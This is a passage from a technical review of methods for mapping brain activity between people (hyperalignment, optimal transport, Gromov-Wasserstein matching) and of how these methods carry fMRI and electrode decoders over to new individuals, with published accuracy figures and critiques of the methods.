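Freer maps have done better on other data. Michalke (2025), in *Functional Inter Subject Alignment Outperforms Anatomical Alignment*, trained classifiers to tell from brain activity whether a person was processing a function word, such as "the", or a content word, such as "house". Accuracy was 63.8% with a form of CCA for many people, 61.1% with hyperalignment and 50.8% with anatomical alignment; chance was 50%. CCA's small lead is hard to interpret because the held-out person's data were mapped into the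 CCA space by linear regression but into the hyperalignment space by rotation.

*Through their eyes* compared hyperalignment with ridge regression, using people who had looked at the same images. Ridge regression puts no condition on the form of R and minimises

‖BR − M‖² + λ‖R‖²,

where M is the other person's recording and λ sets the penalty on large weights. It gave the best results for decoding fine detail. The penalty prevents the map from relying on enormous weights to fit noise, and more shared images make a freer map safer, so the result does not contradict the poor performance of CCA.

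Nonlinear maps, including deep neural networks, loosen the constraint further. Yousefnezhad and colleagues survey several of these, but their own method, supervised hyperalignment, instead uses category labels when fitting the maps. If two people each see two houses and two bottles, ordinary hyperalignment matches one brain's response to the first house with the other brain's response to the same house. Supervised hyperalignment also draws the responses to all the houses together and pushes them away from the responses to the bottles. They report up to 19% better performance than other methods on problems with several categories. But the labels create some of the separation between houses and bottles in the resulting space, so it is weak evidence that the brains keep the categories apart to the same degree.

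### Favouring nearby voxels

ProMises, the model by Andreella and colleagues that adds a preference for nearby voxels, restricts the map differently, by placing a prior on the rotation. The prior is an assumption, made before seeing the responses, about which rotations are plausible. With enough evidence, the recordings can outweigh it.

In a whole-brain test with six people who looked at faces, cats and various objects, accuracy across people rose from 0.4 with anatomical alignment to 0.6 with ProMises. The preference for nearby voxels was fairly weak. Typically, half of the squared weight behind an aligned voxel came from within 19 voxels of it, and 90% came from within 37. The scan slices were 3.5 mm thick, so 19 voxels is more than 6 cm, which is further than the searchlight method can move anything.

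Andreella and colleagues ran ordinary hyperalignment on the *Raiders* data 100 times, adding people in a different order each time, to measure how much the order matters. The standard deviation of its accuracy was only about one percentage point, and in two of the three regions the best orders were more accurate than ProMises.

The whole-brain version of ProMises restricts the map in an unintended way. To make the calculation feasible, it first compresses each recording to as many dimensions as there are time points. *Fast Whole-Brain, Geometry-Aware Functional Alignment for Cross-Subject Decoding* (Barbarant, Meyniel and Thirion, 2026) explains that this loses nothing from the recordings used for the alignment but can lose much of a new one. If researchers align two people using 40 brain maps, every later pattern comes out as a mixture of the same 40 patterns, although the cortical surface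 has about 20,000 points. The data go through this compression even when the prior is at full strength, so that only anatomy counts.

### Matching voxel to voxel

Optimal transport is stricter than a rotation. It regards each voxel's signal as a load to deliver to voxels in the other brain. The cost Cᵢⱼ of sending voxel *i* to voxel *j* is the squared difference between their responses to all the shared stimuli. The method finds the shares Pᵢⱼ that minimise the total cost

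Σᵢⱼ PᵢⱼCᵢⱼ,

on the condition that no share is negative and that every voxel sends and receives the same total amount.

In the earlier example with three voxels, where each response in brain 2 was one voxel further along, the best transport plan moves every signal back one voxel and matches brain 1 exactly. A transport plan fails on the example in which one of brain 2's voxels fell by 1 for a house while one of brain 1's rose by 1, because it has no negative weights and so can't reverse the sign as a rotation can. The house would arrive as (0, −1), two units from brain 1's (0, 1). This is a weakness only if a fall in one brain can really correspond to a rise in another.

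In practice, researchers add a term that spreads each voxel's signal over several destinations, which speeds up the calculation but blurs the result. They can also add anatomy to the cost. Barbarant and colleagues do so in their method, SpectralOT, with

C = (1 − α)C_func + αC_geom,

where C_func compares responses and C_geom compares positions on the folded surface of the cortex. An older method, FUGW, penalises plans that change the distances between pairs of points. On the same graphics card, aligning two people took FUGW about 17 minutes and SpectralOT 34 seconds.

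### Matching connections

All these methods match people's responses to the same stimuli. Connectivity hyperalignment, which Guntupalli and colleagues introduced, uses the same kind of rotation but matches people's connectivity, meaning how strongly each voxel's activity correlates with activity in other parts of the brain.

Connectivity hyperalignment starts with 1,284 target patches spread evenly over the cortex, each with a radius of 13 mm. For each person, it builds a table with one column per voxel and rows that give the strength of each voxel's connection to the targets. At first, the method can match targets across people only by anatomy, so they correspond only roughly. But the targets are large enough that small displacements matter little, and a first, coarse round of alignment improves them. The method then rotates the tables into a common space within searchlights, as response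 hyperalignment does. Because the resulting weights apply to voxels, they can also transform ordinary responses.

Guntupalli and colleagues compared the two kinds of alignment using the same 11 viewers of *Raiders* and the same 24 regions as their test of response hyperalignment. The table gives averages over the regions.

| Measure | Anatomical alignment | Response hyperalignment | Connectivity hyperalignment |
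|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of connectivity profiles | 0.15 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| Similarity of representational geometry | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| Film segments classified correctly | 1.0% | 13.7% | 10.4% |

Each method did best on the kind of data it was fitted to, so comparing them on only one measure would have favoured one method. How well each map worked on the other kind of data is more informative. Connectivity hyperalignment achieved about three quarters of response hyperalignment's gain in film classification without matching any responses directly, and response hyperalignment achieved about four fifths of the other method's gain in connectivity. A map fitted to noise in the responses would not have produced a gain in connectivity, so the two methods must be finding much of the same correspondence between brains.

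### Comparing the methods on the same data

Bazeille and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, with five decoding tasks from four public datasets of 4 to 10 people each. They aligned each person's data to that of one target person, using separate recordings of responses to stimuli such as films or pictures. They then trained a linear classifier on the aligned data and tested it on the target's data. Each person was the target in turn. Most methods used the piecewise approach, with several hundred patches of cortex. The table gives whole-brain accuracy in per cent.

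| Task | Guessing | Anatomical alignment | Searchlight rotation | Piecewise rotation | Piecewise optimal transport | Piecewise SRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinds of written text | 16.7 | 38.2 | 39.0 | 42.0 | 43.5 | 42.4 |
| Kinds of sound | 16.7 | 32.7 | 32.6 | 36.6 | 38.0 | 37.0 |
| Music genres | 20.0 | 31.4 | 33.6 | 33.8 | 33.8 | 33.7 |
| Contents of pictures | 25.5 | 33.3 | 35.2 | 36.4 | 36.6 | 39.6 |
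| Visual memory tasks | 12.5 | 54.1 | 65.5 | 67.4 | 65.3 | 66.2 |
| Average | – | 37.9 | 41.2 | 43.2 | 43.4 | 43.8 |

The three piecewise methods were on average 5 to 6 percentage points more accurate than anatomical alignment, and less than one point apart. Accuracy varied much more between people than between these three methods. On these tasks, aligning the responses at all mattered more than which of the three maps researchers used.

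The methods differed more when each was restricted to a single region suited to the task. The rotation was less accurate than anatomical alignment on the pictures (30.1% against 33.5%) and on the memory tasks (46.5% against 50.2%). The SRM was the best method for pictures and music but reached only 32.6% on the memory tasks, and raising the number of dimensions to as many as 600 did not help much. Optimal transport beat anatomical alignment on all five tasks, although for written text its accuracy was only 24.9%, against 31.0% for the rotation. Optimal transport, the strictest of the three maps, was thus the most dependable, though often not the most accurate.

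Such rankings also depend on how researchers apply each method. An earlier version of the benchmark ranked optimal transport first for the whole brain. The reviewer in *Open reviews* objected that this version fitted one SRM to the entire brain, while most users fit it to a region, and proposed fitting it patch by patch. The published version used this approach, and the SRM ranked first. The reviewer also argued that aligning people in pairs may understate the performance of hyperalignment, which normally uses a group average. Smoothing the data beforehand, the reviewer added, may erase the fine detail that alignment is meant to recover. The published version kept both the pairwise alignment and the smoothing.

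Barbarant and colleagues later compared alignment methods using data from three people who had looked at pictures from 27 categories. They trained a classifier on one person and tested it on another's aligned data, in all six combinations. Average accuracy was 12.1% with anatomical alignment alone, where chance was 3.7%. Of the three functional methods, only SpectralOT did better, at 14.0%, while FUGW reached 10.8% and ProMises 7.5%. The test may have put FUGW at a disadvantage, because it gave anatomy the same weight in every method, and FUGW had done better with a higher weight in another of their experiments. In a reading task with 13 people, FUGW and SpectralOT both beat anatomical alignment and did not differ significantly from each other.

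The same work shows why classification is a better test than the correlation between aligned brain maps. When Barbarant and colleagues set both transport methods to use anatomy alone, the correlations were still higher than with ordinary anatomical alignment. The increase came only from blurring the maps, which raises correlations even when the alignment uses no information about anyone's responses.

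### What a good fit is evidence of

The number of adjustable weights roughly measures a map's freedom. For a region of 500 voxels, an unrestricted linear map has 250,000 per person, about twice as many as a rotation. An SRM with 50 dimensions has 23,725. A strict one-to-one matching of voxels has no adjustable weights, only a choice of pairs. The more freedom a map has, the better it fits the data it was made from, even if the two brains have nothing in common.

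Testing on new data can show that a map has merely fitted noise, but maps that pass the test can still differ in how informative they are. A rotation preserves every distance, so it can align two people's responses to a long film only if their geometries are already similar. A good fit is therefore evidence that the two brains arrange their responses in the same way.

A map that can stretch the data does not show that two brains share the same geometry, even if it works perfectly on new data. If one person always responds to houses twice as strongly as another, a map that halves the first person's response will work for new houses too, although the geometries differ. A flexible nonlinear map could in principle translate between any two codes that carry the same information, however differently they arrange it.

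If the goal is only to read one brain with a classifier trained on another, the best map is the one that predicts new data most accurately, however loose it is. But a claim that two brains share a code needs a stricter test, such as measuring how much of that accuracy remains when the map is limited to rotation.

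## What the map is fitted on: shared experience and its substitutes

Fitting a map between two brains requires evidence about which pattern in one goes with which pattern in the other. Hyperalignment usually gets this evidence from paired data, such as two people's responses to the same moments of a film. These data limit how good the map can be. In 2011, Haxby and colleagues tested how much the data matter by fitting maps on a less varied sample, and later researchers have tried to fit maps without shared material.

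### Narrow and varied samples

Haxby and colleagues fitted one set of maps on people's responses to *Raiders of the Lost Ark* and a second set on their responses to the still pictures, which showed faces and objects at Princeton and animals at Dartmouth. The table gives the accuracy of classifiers trained on other people's data.

| Participants | Task | Map fitted on the film | Map fitted on still pictures |
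|---|---|---|---|
| Princeton | Faces and objects | 63.9% | 62.9% |
| Princeton | Film segments | 65.8% | 17.6% |
| Dartmouth | Animal species | 68.0% | 76.2% |
| Dartmouth | Film segments | 74.9% | 28.3% |

The narrow maps worked as well as the film maps or better on the pictures. Their advantage on the animal pictures was statistically significant, perhaps because the animal experiment sampled the relevant responses more densely than the film did. On the film, which was not the material they were fitted on, the narrow maps did worse than anatomical alignment with no functional map. They identified about 23% of the segments, averaged over all 21 people, while anatomical alignment identified 32.0%.

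The likely reason is that a sample of stimuli constrains a Procrustes rotation only in the directions along which the stimuli produce responses. In the other directions, the calculation fits the rotation to noise. Suppose two brains with three voxels both respond to a face with (2, 0, 0) and to a house with (0, 1, 0). Two maps fit these data perfectly. One leaves every voxel unchanged, and the other reverses the sign of the third. If a shoe produces (0, 0, 3) in both brains, the first map translates the response correctly, but the second turns it into (0, 0, −3).

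The rotation for 500 voxels has 124,750 adjustable numbers. When it is fitted on a single pattern for each of seven categories, the data determine about 3,500 of them and noise determines the rest. A rotation fitted to noise loses the rough correspondence between voxels that anatomical alignment preserves.

The film also provided more data. It ran for about 110 minutes, while the face and object experiment took less than 50, and Haxby and colleagues needed about 85 minutes of the film to reach the highest accuracy. A moment of a crowded, moving scene also produces a more distinctive pattern than a picture of one object. When the researchers classified single scans, with chance set at 14% for both experiments, they were right 74.5% of the time for the film and 32.5% for the still faces and objects.

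A narrow sample lowers accuracy less if it is used only after the maps are fitted. Haxby and colleagues also kept the maps fitted on the film but reduced the common space to the 12 dimensions that varied most across faces and objects. Accuracy on the film was then 50.1%. It was 68.3% with 35 dimensions chosen from the film, and 17.6% with maps fitted on the pictures.

A map fitted on a varied sample can work for things the sample didn't include. Haxby and colleagues refitted the maps after removing every moment of the film that showed a monkey, dog, insect or bird, along with the 30 seconds that followed, because the blood response is slow. Accuracy on the animal species was 67.1% without these scenes and 67.6% with them. For the faces and objects, which included monkeys and dogs, accuracy was 65.0% without the scenes and 64.8% with them.

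The maps must therefore have relied on properties that the missing animals share with other things in the film. This makes sense if each pattern is a mixture of a few dozen common dimensions, because the sample then has to cover those dimensions rather than every object. The film still contained human faces, buildings and other animals, including many snakes, so the test shows that a map can extend to new kinds of animal, but not that a map fitted on a film would work for arithmetic or grief.

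### Using a description of the stimulus

Shared stimuli are often unavailable. The Natural Scenes Dataset is a widely used set of recordings from eight people who looked at thousands of photographs. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Duala* that more than 90% of these photographs differ from person to person. Data from different laboratories may have no stimuli in common. Connectivity hyperalignment can sometimes help, since it matches connections rather than responses. Another option is to match people through a description of what each person saw.

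Wang and colleagues do this with VGG19, a neural network trained to recognise objects in photographs. Its activations serve as a detailed description of any picture. The method converts the brain activity of one person, the source, into the voxels of another, the target:

1. Record the target's responses to a set of pictures and train a decoder that predicts the network's activations for each picture from those responses.
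2. Record the source's responses to other pictures and pass them through a converter, which outputs a pattern over the target's voxels.
3. Apply the target's decoder to the converted pattern, and compare its output with the network's activations for the picture that the source actually saw.
4. Adjust the converter to reduce the difference, leaving the decoder unchanged.

For one picture and one layer of the network, the quantity to minimise is

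‖v − (WΦ(x) + b)‖²,

where *x* is the source's response, Φ(x) is the converted pattern, W and *b* are the target's decoder and *v* holds the network's activations for the picture. Wang and colleagues add this up over all the pictures and layers. No term compares one person's response with the other's, so the two never need to see the same picture.

The formula checks only the decoder's output, so a converter could satisfy it with patterns that the target's brain would never produce. Wang and colleagues therefore compared the converted patterns with the target's real responses to 50 new pictures, for all 20 source-target pairings of five people. An earlier version of the work, *Inter-individual and inter-site neural code conversion and image reconstruction without shared stimuli* (Wang, Ho and colleagues, 2024), reports an average correlation of 0.62 after correcting for scanner noise. For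 individual voxels across the 50 pictures, it was 0.51. Converters fitted directly on paired responses did about equally well.

In that test the source and target had seen the same training pictures, although the method didn't use the pairing. When the two people had non-overlapping halves of the pictures, the correlations fell to 0.56 and 0.41. Much of the drop may be due to the smaller sample, because performance was comparable when both people had the same half. The published version made the test harder by splitting the pictures by category, so a source who had seen dogs, for example, was paired with a target who had not. Accuracy was again close to the accuracy with shared pictures.

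Other checks suggest that the converter learned something about the target's brain and not just about the decoder. A second decoder, trained to predict the activations of a different network, CLIP, decoded the converted patterns almost as well. And when Wang and colleagues predicted each of the target's visual areas from each of the source's, the best predictions came from areas at a similar stage of visual processing.

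They then extended the method to 94 pairs of people from different datasets, with different scanners and no pictures in common. The target had never seen the test pictures, so they could not compare the converted activity with a real response. Instead, they reconstructed the pictures from the converted activity and checked whether each reconstruction resembled the original more than it resembled another picture. These reconstructions were slightly less accurate than those made with a decoder trained on the source's own brain. This is good evidence that the conversion preserves visual content, but weaker evidence that the converted pattern is the one the target would have had.

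Wasserman, Beliy and Urbach (2024), in *Functional Brain-to-Brain Transformation with No Shared Data*, also mapped between brains without shared stimuli. They used recordings from a newer, high-resolution scanner to improve predictions of how people scanned on older machines would respond to images.

All these recordings come with a record of what each person saw. Wang and colleagues also need a network that describes what was seen well, and VGG19 may miss aspects of vision such as motion and depth. They also warn that the training and test pictures in the Natural Scenes Dataset overlap heavily in content, which could make some of the cross-site results look better than they are. Their usual converter is a nonlinear network, so its success does not show that two brains have the same geometry.

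Li and colleagues use a coarser description, the category of each photograph. Two people may have seen different cats, buses and clocks, but if their brains have similar geometries, the average distances between the three categories should be similar. When the method adapts a decoder to a new person, it penalizes differences between that person's category similarities and those of earlier participants. The penalty addresses a weakness of existing methods, which can blur the categories together when they bring a new person into a shared space. But it also assumes that the new person's categories are arranged like everyone else's, so the resulting agreement is not independent evidence that they are.

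### Matching by distances alone

Unpaired alignment uses no record of which items correspond. It relies on representational geometry, the pattern of distances between items. If two people arrange the same items in the same way, those distances may be enough to match the items. *Invariant inter-subject relational structures in high order human visual cortex* found that relations between activity patterns were more consistent across people than the patterns themselves, which supports the premise of a shared arrangement.

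A common method is Gromov-Wasserstein optimal transport. *Gromov-Wasserstein Alignment of Word Embedding Spaces* (Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2018) uses it to translate words between languages without a dictionary. The method compares the distances between items in one space with the distances between items in the other, whereas ordinary optimal transport compares items across the two spaces directly.

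The inputs are two tables of distances, C for one person's items and D for the other's, and a weight for each item, usually the same for all. The output is a table Γ, in which Γᵢⱼ is the share of item *i* that the method assigns to item *j*. Under the same conditions on the shares as in ordinary optimal transport, the method looks for the Γ that minimises

Σ (Cᵢₖ − Dⱼₗ)² ΓᵢⱼΓₖₗ,

with the sum running over every choice of *i*, *j*, *k* and *l*. If *i* goes with *j*, and *k* goes with *l*, then the distance from *i* to *k* should equal the distance from *j* to *l*. The sum adds up the violations of this rule.

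Distances alone can be enough to match items between two people, as an example with three items shows. In one person, items A, B and C form a triangle with AB = 1, BC = 2 and AC = 2.5. In another person, three unlabelled items form a triangle with YZ = 1, XZ = 2 and XY = 2.5. There are six ways to match the corners. A lies on the sides of length 1 and 2.5, and so does Y, so A goes with Y. Similarly, B goes with Z, and C with X. All three side lengths then agree, so their squared differences add up to zero. For the other five matchings, they add up to between 0.5 and 4.5.

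If both triangles are equilateral, all six matchings give a total of zero. The method may return any of them, or a table that spreads each item evenly over all three possibilities. More accurate measurements would not help, because the distances contain no information about which corner is which. Knowing one correct pair would reduce the six matchings to two, and knowing a second would leave only one.

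Even a nearly symmetrical shape can cause errors. Suppose the true sides are 1, 2 and 2.1 in both people, but noise in the second person's data makes the two longer sides swap lengths. A wrong matching then fits perfectly, while the right one has an error of 0.02. A matching with a low total error is therefore consistent with the distances but may still be wrong.

The search can also fail. With 93 items there are about 10¹⁴⁴ one-to-one matchings, too many to check, so computers improve a starting guess step by step. They can get stuck at a matching that no small change improves, even though a much better one exists. Researchers usually repeat the search from many starting points and keep the result with the lowest total.

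Once found, a matching can stand in for paired data. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola use it to compute an ordinary Procrustes rotation, which then translates words that were not part of the matching. If the matching contains mistakes, such as confusing two groups of words, the rotation will carry them over to new words.

### Matching colours between people

The clearest results on people concern colour. An old philosophical puzzle is whether one person's experience of red might be the same as another's experience of green, even though both use the same words. If the colours were evenly spaced on a circle, similarity judgments could not rule this out. Twelve such colours could be matched between two people in 24 ways that preserve every similarity, because the circle can be turned to any of 12 positions and can also be flipped over.

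Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Is my "red" your "red"?*, tested whether real colour judgments are irregular enough to be matched. They asked 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 with atypical colour vision, mostly red-green colour blindness, to rate how similar pairs of colours looked. The 93 colours made thousands of pairs, and each person judged at most 162 of them. The researchers pooled the answers of 128 people at a time and placed the colours as points in a space that reproduced the group's judgments. They then aligned the spaces of two groups without using the colour labels, which they used only to score the result. They repeated this with 20 random pairs of groups.

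| Groups compared | Correct colour ranked first | Correct colour in the top five |
|---|---|---|
| Typical and typical | 51% | 94% |
| Atypical and atypical | 57% | 95% |
| Typical and atypical | 3.8% | 11.7% |
| Guessing | 1.1% | 5.4% |

Between people with the same kind of colour vision, the method matched about half the colours exactly, and most of its mistakes were near misses. Between people with typical and atypical colour vision, it did little better than guessing, probably because people with atypical colour vision judge reds and greens to be similar, while everyone else judges them to be very different.

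An ordinary comparison would have missed much of this difference. In one example, the distance tables of a typical and an atypical group had a correlation of 0.66, which many researchers would call substantial, but the alignment matched only one of the 93 colours. Kawakita and colleagues also simulated pairs of structures with correlations of about 0.7 and found that alignment could be nearly perfect or no better than chance. *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences* (2023), from the same group, reports another example. LAB, a standard formula for colour differences, correlated at 0.71 with the judgments of people with typical vision, but the alignment matched only four of the 93 colours.

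A correlation between two distance tables can be high because the broad categories agree. If cats and dogs are close together, and both are far from houses, swapping the cats with the dogs hardly changes the table. An alignment has to match cats to cats and dogs to dogs, which depends on small differences within each broad category. This makes it a stricter test, but a useful map can exist even when the alignment fails. With the colour labels, a Procrustes rotation might still bring the typical and atypical spaces fairly close, apart from the reds and greens.

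The results apply only to groups, because the study averaged over 128 people. Masafumi Oizumi, who co-led the work, said in a University of Tokyo statement that it therefore could not address how individuals differ. Kawakita and colleagues estimate that aligning two individuals would take more than 4,000 judgments from each.

A match also doesn't prove that two people have the same experience. Kawakita and colleagues treat it as necessary but not sufficient. They note that a language model's colour judgments can also be aligned with people's, and they don't take this as a sign that the model is conscious. This limitation matters less for mapping concepts, since a map only has to match items that play the same role in both systems.

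### Matching brain activity without labels

Unpaired alignment is less reliable with brain recordings, which are noisier than averaged judgments. Nakamura, Kaji and colleagues (2024), in *Unsupervised method for representation transfer from one brain to another*, tried it on fMRI data from seven people who had watched films. They compressed each person's patterns to points on a sphere in 32 dimensions, keeping similar patterns close together. They then selected 1,600 representative points per person and looked for the matching between two people's points that made the distances within each set agree best, using an older relative of the Gromov-Wasserstein method. They computed a rotation from the matching, then adjusted one person's compression to bring the two sets of points closer.

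They scored the result using the held-back labels, measuring how closely each translated pattern pointed in the same direction as the other person's pattern for the same item. A score of 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. A rotation fitted with the labels could score above 0.4. Without labels, some of the 21 pairs of people came close to the score possible with them, and others scored near zero.

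Even the successes relied on information besides brain recordings. The raw fMRI signals varied too much between people and between trials for the method to find a common structure. Nakamura and colleagues described every second of the films in words, converted the descriptions into lists of numbers with a language tool called word2vec, and fitted a model for each person that predicted brain activity from those numbers. They then used each model to estimate that person's responses to 30,000 words, and applied the method to these estimates instead of the raw signals.

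Everyone's estimated responses therefore start from the same word2vec numbers. Some of the similarity between two people's geometries probably comes from those numbers rather than from their brains, which would make the matching easier than with directly measured responses. The method did not use the word labels to match two people, but its input data already depended on knowing what was in the films.

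Without labels, it is also hard to know whether an alignment has succeeded. Nakamura and colleagues could partly judge this from how well the two sets of distances agreed under the best matching, which they could compute without labels. Across pairs of people, this agreement correlated at 0.84 with the quality of the final translation, so researchers could use it to identify pairs that were unlikely to align. It was less useful for choosing among several matchings of the same pair. Across many matchings of one pair of artificial networks, the correlation was only 0.44, and the matching with the best agreement did not always give the best translation.

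## Reading new people through other people's brains

A brain decoder is a program that infers from brain activity what someone is seeing or hearing. The best decoders learn from many hours of one person's recordings, and *Toward Generalizing Visual Brain Decoding to Unseen Subjects* (2024) notes that they hardly work for anyone else. A common space lets researchers get around this by training a decoder on people they have scanned at length, then fitting a map from a new person's brain into the same space. The new person still has to supply data for the map. In recent studies the amount ranged from ten labelled responses to 40 hours of scanning, so an accuracy figure means little unless the amount of data is reported with it.

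### Speech responses from implanted electrodes

Bhattacharjee, Zada and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning brains into a shared space improves their alignment*, studied eight patients who had electrodes on the surface of the brain for clinical reasons. The number and position of the electrodes differed between patients, whereas voxels form a similar grid in everyone. Of the 184 electrodes that responded to language, one patient had 8 and another had 43.

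All eight patients listened to the same 30-minute podcast of about 5,000 words. For each word, the researchers took the activation in the last layer of GPT-2 XL, an older language model, and compressed its 1,600 numbers to 50. They fitted an encoding model, a linear map that predicts each electrode's signal from those 50 numbers. They trained it on nine tenths of the podcast and measured the correlation between predicted and actual signals on the remaining tenth, repeating this until each tenth had been held out once.

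The next step was to fit a shared response model with five dimensions, few enough for the patient with eight electrodes. Projecting a patient's recording into the five dimensions and back keeps mainly what that patient has in common with the others. This filtering raised the average peak correlation from 0.188 to 0.257, an improvement of 37%. The gain was significant at 131 of the 184 electrodes and largest in two areas specialised for language.

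Some of this gain may arise because the filter also removes noise from the test signals, which makes them easier to predict. Suppose a prediction correlates at 0.40 with the part of a signal that the podcast causes, and the recording also contains noise of equal variance. The prediction's correlation with the recorded signal is then 0.40/√2, or 0.28. Removing half of the noise variance raises this correlation to 0.40/√1.5, or 0.33, even though the prediction is the same.

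A control with PCA helps separate the two effects. Bhattacharjee and colleagues pooled everyone's electrodes and reduced them to five dimensions without aligning the patients to one another. PCA also discards noise, but it did significantly worse than the shared space, where the correlation peaked at 0.405 about 200 milliseconds after the word. Shuffling the activations so that they no longer matched the words reduced the correlation to about zero.

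To test the map on a new person, the researchers built the shared space and the encoding model from seven patients. They then set the eighth patient's weights using that patient's recording of nine tenths of the podcast, about 27 minutes. On the remaining tenth, the model trained on other people predicted the eighth patient's filtered signals better than the patient's own model predicted the unfiltered ones. It also did better than a PCA version of the same procedure.

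The researchers also tested the shared space without a language model or a filtered target. They averaged seven patients' shared responses to the held-out tenth, translated the average into the eighth patient's electrodes and compared it with what those electrodes had recorded. The correlation averaged 0.284 (range 0.216 to 0.368). One patient had electrodes only in the right hemisphere, while most of the others' were in the left. That patient's correlation was still 0.305 after the researchers removed everyone else's right-hemisphere electrodes, so the shared signal doesn't depend on matching locations. In a segment-matching test like the one Haxby and colleagues ran on film, accuracy for 40-word passages was 93% with the shared space and 37% with PCA, compared with 1.6% for guessing.

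These are strong results for 27 minutes of data, but the test passages came from the same podcast as the data used to fit the map. The results show that the map works on new sentences from that podcast. A different speaker or subject might be harder.

### Moving a language decoder to another person

A decoder works in the opposite direction, from brain activity to words. *Semantic reconstruction of continuous language from non-invasive brain recordings* (Tang, LeBel and colleagues, 2023) describes one that uses fMRI. The decoder proposes word sequences, uses an encoding model to predict the brain response to each one, and keeps the sequences whose predictions best match the scan. The output tends to preserve the meaning of a story rather than its exact words.

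Decoders trained on other people's data did substantially worse than decoders trained on a person's own data. Science News' *Neuroscientists decoded people's thoughts using brain scans* reported that each decoder worked only for the person whose data it was trained on. This was reassuring for privacy, since it seemed that nobody could read a person's brain without first getting many hours of their cooperation.

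*Semantic decoding across participants and stimulus modalities* (Tang and Huth, 2024) used functional alignment to apply decoders trained on some people to another person. The researchers scanned three people and treated each in turn as the new person, with the other two as references. They trained the references' decoders on brain responses to 10 hours of stories, then fitted linear converters that predict every voxel in a reference brain from the new person's voxels. Finally, they passed the new person's responses to an unfamiliar story through the converters and into the references' decoders.

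| Data from the new person | Whose decoder | Score (standard deviations above chance) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 hours of stories | Their own | 15.3 |
| 70 minutes of stories | Other people's | 9.2 |
| 70 minutes of silent films | Other people's | 8.3 |

The borrowed decoders also beat decoders trained from scratch on the same small amount of the new person's data. The scores measure how clearly the output differs from chance, so a score of 9.2 against 15.3 doesn't mean the borrowed decoder recovered 60% as much of the story. Tang and Huth describe its output as correct in meaning but less precise and less consistent.

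The silent films are the more surprising case, because the new person supplied no responses to language. A map is reliable only in the directions that its fitting data cover, so silent films must evoke many of the same response patterns as spoken stories. Using silent films could help people with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. Some of them can't follow the stories researchers normally use for training, as Alexander Huth explained in Live Science's *AI 'brain decoder' can read a person's thoughts*.

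It also weakens the earlier reassurance about privacy. The new person must still cooperate for 70 minutes, but someone who agrees to watch silent films in a scanner may not realise that the recording could help others decode language from their brain.

Other people's data help less when there is already plenty of data from the person being decoded. *Optimizing fMRI Data Acquisition for Decoding Natural Speech with Limited Participants* (2025) used a dataset of eight people with several hours of recordings each, and found that training on several people worked no better than training on one. With that much data per person, differences between people may cancel out the benefit of the extra examples.

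### Reconstructing pictures after one hour in the scanner

The same trade-off appears in vision. *Aligning brain functions boosts the decoding of visual semantics in novel subjects* (2023) aligned people's brain responses to videos and pictures. This improved decoding for a new person by up to 75% over anatomical alignment, and it beat a decoder trained on that person alone when less than 100 minutes of their data were available. *Through their eyes* aligned people using their responses to 982 photographs that everyone had seen, which made up about a tenth of each person's recordings. Decoding across people was then about as good as within one person, and only slightly worse when the alignment used a half or a quarter of those photographs.

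MindEye2, a 2024 system that reconstructs pictures from fMRI, can work for a new person who has seen none of the photographs the others saw. Each person has a separate linear layer, which turns their roughly 13,000 to 16,000 voxels into 4,096 shared numbers. A network common to everyone turns these into the activations that CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, produces for the photograph. An image generator then draws a picture from them. So CLIP's activations give different people's brain data a common reference, as a shared film does in hyperalignment.

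According to *VoxelFormer* (Le, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), MindEye2 first learns from about 250 hours of scans from seven people in the Natural Scenes Dataset. It then needs as little as one hour of scans from an eighth person, which covers about 750 picture viewings, with a record of each picture. Its reconstructions are comparable in quality to those its predecessor produced after 40 hours of one person's data.

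MindEye2 still does much better with more scanning. In a common test called image retrieval, the program uses a brain response to pick the right photograph out of 300. In the reverse test, brain retrieval, it uses a photograph to pick the right brain response. Guessing would succeed 0.3% of the time in either test. With one hour of scanning from the new person, MindEye2 scores 79.0% on image retrieval and 57.4% on brain retrieval. With all 40 hours, it scores 98.8% and 98.3%.

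Several later systems use the same hour better. *MindAligner* (2025) learns an explicit map from the new person's voxels to those of a known person and leaves the decoder as it is. MindBridge generates artificial shared stimuli, and MindTuner adjusts only a small set of added weights. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *StableMind*, keep the new person's linear layer from fitting noise by mixing its output with that of the earlier people's layers, in a ratio of nine to one. They also blur some of the training photographs, because an hour of fMRI can't support the finest details. They compared the systems on four people:

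| System, with one hour from the new person | Image retrieval | Brain retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| MindEye2 | 79.0% | 57.4% |
| MindBridge | 79.6% | 56.7% |
| MindAligner | 78.9% | 75.3% |
| MindTuner | 83.0% | 76.0% |
| StableMind | 84.0% | 81.7% |

The averages hide large differences between people. StableMind's image retrieval was 95.1% for the easiest person to decode and 71.9% for the hardest, a gap of 23 percentage points, while the gap between the best and worst systems was about 5 points. The average is therefore a poor guide to whether such a decoder would work for a particular person.

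StableMind's three new components also account for less of its improvement over MindEye2 than the table suggests. For the first of the four people, brain retrieval was 77.6% with MindEye2 and 93.0% with StableMind. StableMind without those components already reached 89.9%, so most of the improvement came from other changes to the training.

Reconstructed pictures can make brain decoding look more successful than it is, because an image generator produces realistic pictures whatever input it receives. *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity* (2024) urges scientists to assess decoding carefully to avoid misleading the public. In *Latent Prediction Yields Cross-Subject Alignable Representations in Sensory-Evoked fMRI* (2026), Jassim, Bosch and colleagues replaced the brain data with zeros and compared the resulting pictures with the originals using SSIM, a common measure of visual similarity.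 The blank input scored 0.350, almost the same as the 0.354 for real brain data. On image retrieval, the blank input scored 0.3% and real data scored 97.2%, so retrieval is the safer test.

### Aligning people without shared or labelled pictures

Even one hour of data has to come with a record of every photograph the person saw. Jassim and colleagues tried to align two people without that record. They trained a separate network, called an encoder, for each of four people in the Natural Scenes Dataset. Each person had seen 9,000 photographs that nobody else saw, up to three times each. The encoder receives part of the brain's response to one showing of a photograph and learns to predict its own representation of the missing parts, taken from the response to another showing. Scanner noise differs between the two showings, so the encoder can predict only the response to the photograph.

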